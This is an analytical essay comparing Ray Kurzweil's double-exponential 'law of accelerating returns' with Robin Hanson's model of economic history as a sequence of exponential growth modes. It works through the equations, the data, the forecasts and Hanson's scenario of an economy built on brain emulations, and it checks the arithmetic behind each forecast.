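# Robin Hanson's growth modes compared with Kurzweil's accelerating returns

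## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the shapes of growth curves

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor best known for machines that read print and recognise speech, has published forecasts about technology since the 1980s. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, bases his forecasts on the long history of economic growth. Both expect a sudden and very large speed-up in the coming decades, with a central role for machines that have the abilities of human minds. Both call this a "singularity", which obscures how much their reasoning differs. Kurzweil extends one smooth curve of technological progress whose growth rate itself keeps rising, while Hanson sees long periods of steady growth with a few abrupt jumps between them, and expects another jump.

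### Three growth curves

The disagreement is largely about growth rates, so it helps to write the candidate curves as equations. Let W be the growing quantity and t the time in years.

Under exponential growth, W rises by the same percentage every year. The equation is dW/dt = gW, and its solution is W = W₀e^(gt). The doubling time is constant at ln 2/g. A savings account that pays 7 percent a year doubles about every ten years, whatever the balance.

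Under double exponential growth, the growth rate rises exponentially: dW/dt = g₀e^(kt)W, which gives W = W₀ exp[(g₀/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]. Doubling times keep shrinking, but W stays finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as W increases. The simplest case is dW/dt = cW², with the solution W = W₀/(1 − t/T), where T = 1/(cW₀). At t = T the denominator is zero and the solution becomes infinite. The solution also becomes infinite at a finite time if the exponent 2 is replaced by any other exponent greater than one.

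| Years elapsed | Exponential: 2^(t/10) | Double exponential: 2^(2^(t/10) − 1) | Hyperbolic: 50/(50 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 30 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
| 49 | 30 | 486 million | 50 |
| 50 | 32 | 2.1 billion | infinite |
| 60 | 64 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | no meaningful value |

The exponential column doubles every ten years. The double exponential doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second and four times in the third. The hyperbola takes 25 years to double the first time, then 12.5, then 6.25, and the intervals keep halving forever but add up to exactly 50 years. With these constants, it grows the slowest of the three for most of those 50 years, so a record of slow growth does not rule out a hyperbola.

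### Feedback, S-curves and computers

Kurzweil's growth curve is a double exponential, which he explains by feedback. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolution uses the methods produced in one stage to create the next, so each stage comes sooner than the last. He treats technology as a faster continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years, and the body plans of the Cambrian period took tens of millions. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By 1000 AD a fundamental change of technique took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. He thinks people miss this acceleration because any short stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line, and they extend that line into the future.

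Kurzweil argues that technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially, even though each single technology, or "paradigm", does not. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end as the method exhausts its potential. A new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens, and the chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. This is his answer to the objection that exponential growth in nature stops, as when rabbits arrive in Australia, multiply, and run out of food. Matter and energy set a final limit, but in his models nobody reaches it this century.

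Kurzweil's main evidence is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He treats Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as the fifth paradigm in a series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. He plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, and the points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

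### The derivation

The mathematics takes only a few lines in the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them. Better knowledge makes proportionately better computers:

V = c₁W

Computers in turn help people add to that knowledge, at a rate proportional to their power:

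dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), an exponential with a constant doubling time. Feedback from each advance to the next, which most readers know as the central idea of the law, therefore does not by itself make the growth rate rise.

The rise comes from a second assumption. As computers become more useful, people spend more on improving them. A handful of projects in the 1940s had become an industry with more than a trillion dollars a year in revenue by 2005. Kurzweil lets the resources N grow exponentially at a rate of their own, N = c₃e^(c₄t), and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to resources as well as to computing power:

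dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], a double exponential, with W₀ now standing for a constant of integration and not the starting value. (The 2001 essay has an earlier version with a slip in it. Its final formula reduces to an exponential of t², whose growth rate climbs in a straight line.)

Kurzweil's curve differs from an ordinary exponential only because of N, spending on computing, whose path he assumes rather than derives. If spending levelled off, growth would be exponential again. If it rose in proportion to knowledge, the right-hand side would contain W² and the curve would be hyperbolic. In the appendix, Kurzweil works through several equations that reach infinity at a finite date. He rejects them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data fit a double exponential. He prefers dW/dt =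 W + W ln W, which also leads to a double exponential. The logarithm represents a network effect in which a network that doubles in size becomes more valuable to each member, but not twice as valuable.

### The line straightens

The appendix also fits a curve to the twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

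The doubling time on this curve falls from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.0 in 1958 and 1.2 in 2000. If extended, the curve reaches 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, in 2023, and 10²⁶, his estimate for all human brains together, around 2049.

The date of that forecast has passed, and Kurzweil has published figures that can be used to check it. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. The fitted curve implies a gain of roughly 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. In a Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he put the latest figure at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar. At that rate, $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about one seventy-fifth of the brain's capacity, which he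 had expected it to buy by 2023. The comparison is rough because the two books use different lists of machines and measure dollars differently.

Kurzweil now describes the chart as simple exponential growth. In the interview he calls it an "absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", and in the book a roughly straight one, with a doubling about every sixteen months. His starting figure for 1939, 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar, implies some 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every nineteen months on average. The difference between nineteen and sixteen months implies a little acceleration, but far less than the steady rise in the growth rate that the 2005 model requires. The S-curve argument has held up better, since exponential growth did continue through successive changes of hardware. But the second level of growth, which depends on N, is missing from his own data.

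### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil estimates that the "paradigm-shift rate", his term for the overall pace of technical change, doubles every decade. From this, Kurzweil (2005) concluded in *The Singularity Is Near* that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000.

Kurzweil appears to have counted each decade as ten years at its closing rate, the rate reached at the end of the decade, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress for the century. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk he gave in San Francisco, the next 90 years match 10,000 years of change and the next 100 match 20,000. Closing rates give 10,220 and 20,460. This method overstates the total because progress is slower until the end of each decade. If the rate climbs continuously, the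 century's total is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, which is (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years. Continuous growth would also need 30 calendar years to produce a century of progress, rather than the 25 he gave.

None of this changes the order of magnitude. The unit is a weaker point, because no one can measure a "year of progress" directly. The evidence for the ten-year doubling comes from lists of milestones in biology and technology, with intervals such as the two billion years from the origin of life to complex cells and the fourteen years from the personal computer to the World Wide Web. Kurzweil answered the charge of cherry-picking by pooling fifteen lists from different authors, all of which show the acceleration. The acceleration could still be partly an effect of memory, if everyone who compiles such a list divides the recent past more finely than the distant past.

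### 2029, 2045 and the merger

Two of Kurzweil's dates have stayed fixed. The first is 2029, when he expects a computer to pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a machine and with people and cannot tell which is which. He named that year in 1999, when many observers thought it would take a century or never happen. His 2024 book reports that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from the 2040s and 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and has since been as early as 2026. This forecast has held up far better than his hardware curve, perhaps because developers can spend far more than $1,000 on one AI system.

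Kurzweil's second date is 2045, when he expects the Singularity, a period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his reasoning. He expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy that much, and each year's new machines will add a billion times humanity's total. Kurzweil dates the Singularity to the mid-2040s because he thinks the change in the early 2030s will not yet be profound enough.

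AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil gives no reason for choosing a billionfold as the threshold, since machines that merely equalled humanity might already be disruptive enough. This is a good objection, and a lower threshold would be reached earlier. But assuming a constant doubling time makes the date later. If $1,000 bought 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023 and that figure doubles every sixteen months, it will reach 10²⁶ only in about 2075. Spending ten times as much would bring that date forward by little more than four years.

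Kurzweil has nonetheless kept the 2045 date. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report published by itmania.hu in September 2026, says he still stands by his forecasts. He now associates the year with a merger of human minds and machines. He expects people in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. By 2045, he predicts, the artificial layers will have extended human minds many millions of times over. His earlier books gave a similar role to blood-cell-sized robots in the brain's capillaries.

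The merger of humans and machines also supports Kurzweil's theory by explaining how progress could keep accelerating. Acceleration should stall when it reaches the speed of human thought, but Kurzweil argues that people will think faster too. A thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, would each experience a thousand years of work in one year and use some of that time to make themselves faster still. He insists that the result would still be a human civilisation, and he does not see the machines as a rival species.

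### A horizon, not an infinity

Several critics took "singularity" to mean a point where the curve becomes infinite. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the most use of this reading, on his blog The Technium. *The Singularity Is Always Near* points out that an exponential has no special moment. On a linear scale, it always seems to shoot upwards around the present, so Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and announced the same imminent event. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later because he thinks people are still under the illusion.

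In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) readily conceded that the singularity is not a literal infinity, and he had already written in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite. He explained that the metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see, where densities are large but finite. He also agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but replied that its effects differ along the curve. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, a few thousand scientists noticed. When it later grew from 10 million to 80 million, also an eightfold increase, it changed the world. This is a fair answer, but if the mathematics marks no special date, then 2045 depends entirely on a judgement about how much computing it takes to transform human life.

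Kelly's second complaint was about the chart of milestones, which plots the time to the next event against the time before the present, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall on a straight line. Because the gap between events shrinks in proportion to their distance from the present, the line describes a hyperbola that reaches infinity on the day the chart was drawn. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line and found that the singularity was already here. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and wrote that the chart shows only that change has accelerated. He said a straight line can be extended only if the time axis is linear and new paradigms are ready to continue the trend. His chart of computing per dollar has a linear time axis, and the straight line on it represents growth with a constant doubling time.

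## Hanson's model of economic history as a sequence of growth modes

Kurzweil measures progress by milestones and the price of computing, while Hanson uses world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. Economists had already tried to estimate this quantity. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of world product as a short series of growth modes. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. In his preferred fit, each mode is more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson revised the paper several times, and the numbers below come from the May 2000 version unless another date is given.

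### Fifty-four estimates

Most of the series is inference, because nobody recorded world output before the nineteenth century. It comes from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) by Bradford De Long, an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, who multiplied estimates of population by estimates of output per head. De Long used existing income figures for 1820 onwards. In those figures, until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more output per head. He assumed that the same relation held before 1820, when extra food mostly meant more surviving children, and used it to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. Before 1500, the series is little more than a population series, because the estimated incomes stay close to subsistence, at $92 a head in one million BC and $138 in 1500.

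In Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of the paper, De Long describes this as a way to "make data up out of thin air". He checks it against skeletons, which show that people before industry were short and badly nourished, as very poor people would be. He also adds a further fourfold gain in output per head since 1800 to account for goods that did not exist before, a factor he calls somewhat arbitrary.

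Hanson dropped De Long's three earliest points, which rested on speculations from 1960, and added two newer population estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. That left 54 points, very unevenly spread. More than a quarter of the dates in De Long's table fall after 1900, while the whole hunting era before 10,000 BC has only two points. The estimates for the early farming era are no more reliable. De Long took his populations from the economist Michael Kremer, and *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, by Ben Garfinkel, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. De Long notes that for around 5000 BC, almost exactly when farming takes over in Hanson's model, one author's population estimate is eight times higher than the others.

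### Two ways to combine exponentials

Hanson first tried a plain sum of exponentials. Each term has its own starting size and growth rate, so a fast-growing term that starts as a negligible part of the total eventually outgrows the rest. The best four-term fit has doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 860-year term becomes the largest in 4700 BC, the 58-year term in 1730 and the 15-year term in 1903. Its average error is 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004.

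These percentages must be errors in the logarithm of world product. De Long's series falls by a fifth between 1100 and 1300, and a sum of growing exponentials can only rise, so it could not fit the series that closely. Hanson measures world product in units of one person living at subsistence. The medieval economy was about 400 million such units, so an error of 1.8 percent in the logarithm means a factor of about 1.4 in world product.

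The 58-year term bothered Hanson. It matches no obvious historical era and seems to be there only because a plain sum changes over too quickly to follow the Industrial Revolution. So he replaced the sum with a CES combination (constant elasticity of substitution), a formula that economists use to combine inputs:

C(x, y, a) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a sets how sharp the change is. With a = 1 the formula is the plain sum. As a becomes very large, C approaches whichever of x and y is larger, and the economy switches at once. The role of a is easiest to see in the growth rate of C, which is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes:

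g = (xᵃgₓ + yᵃg_y)/(xᵃ + yᵃ)

The ratio of the weights, (y/x)ᵃ, grows at the rate a(g_y − gₓ), so the transition is slow when a is small. Hanson writes that the two growth rates add up at a = 0, but the formula gives their average. With three modes, he first combines hunting and farming, then combines the result with industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest term | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of world product | CES parameter a |
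|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150-fold | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140-fold | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The top row describes the size of the largest animal brains since the Cambrian period, and Hanson adds it as the growth process that mattered before there were people. The 16 in that row counts doublings of brain size. The row is not part of the fit. Hanson prefers the CES fit, which has an average error of 1.7 percent and a total squared error 8.5 percent smaller than that of the four-term sum.

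### Farming arrived sharply, industry gradually

Hanson explains the two values of a in economic terms. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so one substituted for the other, and a is well above 1. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology improved farms. Because farming and industry complemented each other, a is far below 1 and the transition to industry is slow. On the fitted values, farming's weight in the growth rate rose from a tenth to nine tenths in about 2,400 years, fewer than three of its own doubling times. The same rise takes about 430 years for industry, or 68 of its doubling times, with its midpoint in 2020.

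That midpoint puzzled the programmer Hal Finney (2000), who commented on an earlier draft on a mailing list. He doubted that agriculture still outproduced industry, and thought a doubling time of 6.3 years seemed too fast. Hanson (2000) replied that in the middle of a transition the growth rate is only half its eventual value, so the 15-year doubling time of the previous half-century fits. By May he had conceded that the labels could not be taken literally and that much of the non-farm economy must belong to the "old" mode. He tentatively suggested that the new mode might be the exchange of knowledge within networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took around a century to double.

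Hanson's forecasts in weeks all start from the 6.3-year doubling time, and Finney's doubt about that figure deserves more weight than Hanson gave it. The fitted curve has doubling times shortening from about 17 years in the mid-1960s to 14 in the mid-1990s. But in De Long's own series, they lengthen over these best-measured decades, from about 12 years in the 1960s to more than 17 in the 1990s. World output has never doubled in anything close to six years.

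### Why a faster mode has to wait

Hanson's simplest explanation for why the economy did not grow faster earlier is that a new growth mode cannot work until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In a variant that includes chance, people in a larger economy make more attempts to find a new mode, and so tend to find one when the economy is around a certain size. The new mode can exist in a small part of the economy long before anyone can see it in economy-wide totals. Many things grow faster than the economy for a while, but nearly all of them slow down when the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, the rest of the economy reorganizes around one of them, and total growth speeds up to match.

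Within a mode, two forces roughly cancel. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a bigger economy explores more ideas, which speeds it up. Hanson does not show why this balance should hold for thousands of years and then break. In his blog post *The Growth Groove Game*, he admits that "we just don't know" which features sustain each mode. He guesses that hunters gained the ability to pass on behaviour through culture, that farmers could share innovations in the form of seeds and animals, and that industry grew out of networks of experts, at first in agriculture. Many rival candidates, such as writing, existed for a long time without changing the growth rate much, so they could explain a new mode only through a threshold effect.

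### From 6.3 years to two weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of the three unrounded speed-ups in the table gives next doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which he calls "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The forecast's precision depends on the choice of model. The four-term sum fits almost as well, and extrapolating from its past speed-ups gives next doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. Hanson first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), which gave a similar range, from one month to four years.

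The predicted date varies even more because it depends on which feature of past modes Hanson assumes will repeat. That feature could be the total amount by which a mode enlarged world product, or the number of times the leading term doubled while it led. The date also depends on whether he includes the era of brain growth in the comparison.

| Model and assumption | Next transition, judged by the economic modes | Judged by brain growth |
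|---|---|---|
| Four-term sum, same growth of world product | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, same growth of world product | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, same number of doublings while leading | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

The last row is easy to reproduce. The economy doubled 7.6 times while farming was the dominant growth mode, and 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each, counted from 2020, end in about 2067. Three of the ten dates had already passed without a transition when Hanson wrote, and two are after 2100.

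Hanson also illustrated a transition as gradual as the industrial one, but to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks. In his example, growth in 2040 is less than 0.4 percent above its usual rate, which no statistician would notice. In 2041 it is 6 percent above. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Even a far slower mode, with a doubling time of two years, would be short by historical standards. Twenty doublings would take forty years, and Hanson expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of that.

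### A test from 1900, and a harder one

Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and then forecasting the twentieth century. The four-term sum gave a 35-fold rise in world product, compared with an actual rise of 37-fold. The CES model gave only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its doubling time of 6.4 years was very close to the actual figure. Hanson concluded that the models are less reliable on timing than on growth rates.

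Without De Long's allowance for new goods, that 37-fold rise would be 19-fold. The allowance also affects the nineteenth-century data, so removing it would change the forecasts too, and the closeness of 35 to 37 is weak evidence of how much the economy truly grew. The test is also easier than the forecast it is meant to support, because industrial growth was well under way by 1900 and the models only had to continue it.

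A harder test is to forecast the industrial mode from 1700, using only the table's figures for brains, hunting and farming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives a next doubling time of 3.7 or 6 years, close to the fitted 6.3. But if farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, industry would have taken over in about AD 3200, some 1,200 years later than it did. The test makes the method look slightly better than it is, since the figures come from a fit to the full data, but it supports Hanson's view that the speed of the next mode is easier to forecast than its date.

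### The later restatements

The forecast became well known through shorter versions. In *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions*, Hanson (2006) says the economy should double every week or two in the next mode, after a transition of less than fifteen years. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his June 2008 article for engineers in IEEE Spectrum, gives doubling times of about 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry, and past speed-ups of 60-fold to 250-fold. He concludes there that the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

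That does not follow from a doubling time of 15 years. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. Dividing 6.3 years by the same factors gives nine days to five and a half weeks, so Hanson seems to have used the industrial doubling time from the CES fit even though he printed 15 years. He gives both figures in a passage in Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, where output doubles every fifteen years, sixty times as fast as under farming, and is slowly approaching a "real" industrial doubling time of about six years.

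His date for the next transition has the same problem. By his count in 2008, the economy had doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so another transition seemed overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, he expects the transition by around 2075. Six more doublings of 15 years each would take until 2098. They would finish by 2075 only if growth sped up along the CES curve, which it had not been doing. In a later blog post, *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson puts the next mode's doubling time at about a month, which is consistent with a current doubling time of 15 years.

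The magazine article also overstates Hanson's confidence. It opens with him saying he expects a change "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, Hanson called this too bold and posted his draft, in which he had written only that such a change "may follow" and might be just as dramatic.

### Eight parameters and three speed-ups

The difference from the hyperbola, 1.8 percent against 10, is less impressive than it looks. The sum of four exponentials has eight free parameters, a size and a growth rate for each term. The CES model also has eight, made up of three sizes, three rates and two values of a. A simple hyperbola has only two. A curve with eight parameters will nearly always fit the data more closely than one with two, and Hanson reports no test that penalises the extra parameters. His errors also come in long swings of 500 to 1,500 years, in which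 neighbouring points miss in the same direction, so the 54 points contain much less information than 54 independent points would.

The forecast rests on an even smaller sample of three speed-ups, one of which compares human numbers with the size of animal brains. Finney's comments preserve the tables of the March 2000 draft, from before Hanson replaced the early population figures. In that draft's CES fit, the first mode doubled every 1.37 million years and the second every 130,000 years, a speed-up of only about tenfold. If the next speed-up were also tenfold, the new doubling time would be about seven months. Hanson had good reason to discard forty-year-old guesses, but the pattern of hundredfold jumps appeared only after he had changed the data and chosen brains as the earlier mode.

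Even if the pattern is real, three cases are too few to predict the next doubling time to within a week. If the three speed-ups in the May table are random draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95 percent range for the next doubling time runs from about four days to seven weeks. The same calculation for the four-term sum gives a range too wide to be a useful forecast, from about three hours to nearly five centuries.

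The blogger Holden Karnofsky makes the more basic objection in *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed. He still finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, and Hanson has never claimed much more for it. In the March draft Hanson called his data "questionable" and his model "vastly oversimplified". The May version says the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, while the October version, which Karnofsky quotes, says it "could see" one. The abstract of Hanson's later version says that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode, although it gives a doubling time of days rather than weeks. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, Hanson argues that the data on the largest scale are very limited, but that it would be crazy not to notice whatever patterns they contain.

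## Brain emulations as the cause of the next growth mode

Hanson estimates the speed of the next mode from the growth record, but the record doesn't show what would cause it. In IEEE Spectrum he looks for the cause by elimination. Improving one part of a complex system brings smaller and smaller gains to the whole. For example, computers double in power every couple of years, but people who use them for word processing hardly notice. Hanson thinks the same is true of individual industries, since farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which in 2008 was less than 10 percent of American output. Wages, however, take about two thirds of all income in rich countries, and Hanson counts much of the rest as an indirect payment for labour,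 because company profits largely reflect entrepreneurs' earlier efforts. He concludes that the most likely cause is something that replaces human labour or greatly improves it.

The elimination is weak because industry was itself a small part of a farming economy when it began, so a sector's present share does not firmly limit its future share. For growth, labour's share of the economy matters less than how slowly the number of workers can increase. In a talk on his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson points out that factories can make machines very quickly, but that many more machines are not much use to the same number of workers. Nobody can double the number of workers every 15 years, so economies have grown mainly by making better machines. Workers that could be made in factories would remove this constraint.

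### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson's candidate for such a worker is a whole brain emulation, or "em", a computer model of a particular person's brain that responds to signals as that brain would. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compared the idea to moving an old program to a new computer when explaining it to the science journalist John Horgan. A programmer could study the program and rewrite it, or could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the program without knowing how it works.

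Emulating a brain requires three technologies: cheap, fast parallel computers; scans that record each cell's type and connections in fine spatial and chemical detail; and a model of how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. It does not require a theory of thought. Hanson expected all three technologies within roughly a century, with the cell models probably taking longest. In 2008 he could point to only small progress. A Swiss project had modelled about 10,000 neurons of a rat's brain, and a Stockholm team had simulated 8 million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

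The economics of ems depend on the cost of copying them. Hanson guessed that the first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. He told Horgan that a scenario deserves a book if it has at least a one percent chance of happening, and that the em scenario meets that threshold. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he calls ems "a good guess" for the source of the next transition.

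### Machines raise wages until they can do most jobs

Machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing explosive growth, so Hanson has to explain why ems would be different. In his explanation, machines substitute for people within a task but complement them across tasks, because doing one task better makes it more valuable to do the others well. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands, but raised the pay of machinists and car designers. So far, the complementary effect has usually been larger.

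In his Spectrum article, Hanson compares the tasks in an economy to a landscape, with the most human tasks on high ground and an ocean covering those that machines do best. Cheaper or better machines raise the water. If the land slopes steadily, the shoreline moves inland gradually and most workers gain. But if the water reaches a wide plateau, a small further rise floods a vast number of jobs at once. Hanson expects a plateau if the cheapest smart machines are brain emulations, since an emulation's ability relative to a person's should be about the same across most tasks.

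### The growth equation

Hanson had already put this argument into a formal model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output Y depends on the general level of technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M, and all other capital K, which includes education:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

In Hanson's model, labour is the sum of human and machine workers. A machine worker costs the same as any other computer, and computer prices fall steadily. At first nobody builds machine workers, because an ordinary computer earns its owner more, and wages rise in proportion to output per person. Once machine workers become worth building, investors build them until they earn no more than other computers do, and wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

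Steady growth follows one equation in both periods. Here g_A and g_H are the growth rates of technology and the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall:

g_Y = (g_A + α̃g_H + γ̃p) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Before machine workers arrive, α̃ = α and γ̃ = γ. After they arrive, α̃ drops to zero and γ̃ becomes α + γ, because computers do the work that people did. Hanson's example uses α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with technology improving by 1 percent a year, the population growing by 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halving every two years (p = 0.347).

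| | Before machine workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | 0.0207 | 0.1036 |
| Denominator | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Growth rate per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |

The numerator rises fivefold because falling computer prices now affect the whole of labour's contribution. The denominator halves because the economy can now produce almost all its own inputs. These changes correspond to two of the 2008 article's three reasons for faster growth, that workers get cheaper as computers do and that they can be manufactured on demand. Manufacturing workers on demand adds little to growth by itself. If computer prices stopped falling on the day machine workers arrived, the equation would give growth of about 4.3 percent a year, the same as before. Hanson's jump in growth therefore depends on the falling price of computing, the trend that Kurzweil plots.

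The result is less sensitive to humans keeping some jobs, as they might if customers pay for the status of a human servant. If people keep a fifth of labour's former contribution (α̃ = 0.05), the new doubling time is 27 months. Hanson also replaced the single switch with a continuous range of jobs that computers take over one after another. He assumed that the human advantage is three times as great in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, and that output per person grows by 22 percent a year. Computers then go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years.

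An 18-month doubling time is still much longer than the weeks Hanson extrapolates from past growth modes. Raising the three exponents by a fifth, and assuming slower progress in general technology to keep past growth unchanged, brings it below six months. To reach one month with the other figures unchanged, the denominator would have to shrink from 0.23 to about 0.012. Hanson says in the talk that standard theory makes a monthly doubling plausible, but his equation produces one only if diminishing returns are very small but not zero.

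### A year or two of ems

In the book, Hanson starts from an economy that doubles every month and considers how people and ems would live in it. He applies ordinary supply and demand, and assumes little regulation and nobody in overall charge. When anyone can copy a good worker, copies multiply until wages fall to the cost of running one, far below what a human needs to survive. Only strict worldwide control of em numbers would prevent that. A subsistence wage still buys an em a pleasant virtual world without hunger or disease, because virtual luxury takes little computing, but the em spends most of its time working.

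Most ems would descend from the few hundred most productive humans. An em plumber might split into a thousand copies every morning, each of which does a two-hour job. All but one would then end or retire, and the remaining one would remember years of short working days. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so ems could retire cheaply by slowing down. Hanson's best guess is that a typical working em runs at a thousand times human speed. A month would feel like most of a century to such an em, so an economy that doubles every month would seem more stable to it than ours does to us.

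Humans would all have to stop working for a living at about the same time. They would start out owning all the capital, which would double along with the economy, so as a group they would get rich very fast. Anyone who owned nothing except the ability to work could starve without insurance or some form of sharing. Hanson thinks ems would leave human property alone because ems and humans would depend on the same institutions, just as workers today do not rob pensioners because they share institutions with them. He is less sure what happens afterwards. He expects the era to last only a year or two, because past modes ended after a limited number of doublings and he does not want to project more than about twenty.

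Kurzweil expects people to merge with computers by connecting their brains to them, which keeps them at the front of progress. In Hanson's economy, nearly everyone alive at the transition holds investments but takes no active part. Hanson also assumes, for simplicity, that people can copy, pause, erase, speed up or slow down an em but cannot edit a mind or join parts of two, a technique the merger needs. His forecast requires ems to be cheap and to match people at most mental work, but it doesn't require minds to become more intelligent.

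### Steady growth is an assumption

Hanson's theory of growth modes requires the economy to settle at a new constant growth rate after the transition, but simple models in which labour can be manufactured tend to produce growth that keeps accelerating. Suppose output is Y = AK, where A is the level of technology and K includes machine workers as well as factories, and the economy reinvests a share s of its output. K then grows at the rate sA. If technology stays constant, growth is exponential. If technology improves by a fixed percentage each year, growth is double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve. If technology improves faster as the economy gets bigger, growth is hyperbolic.

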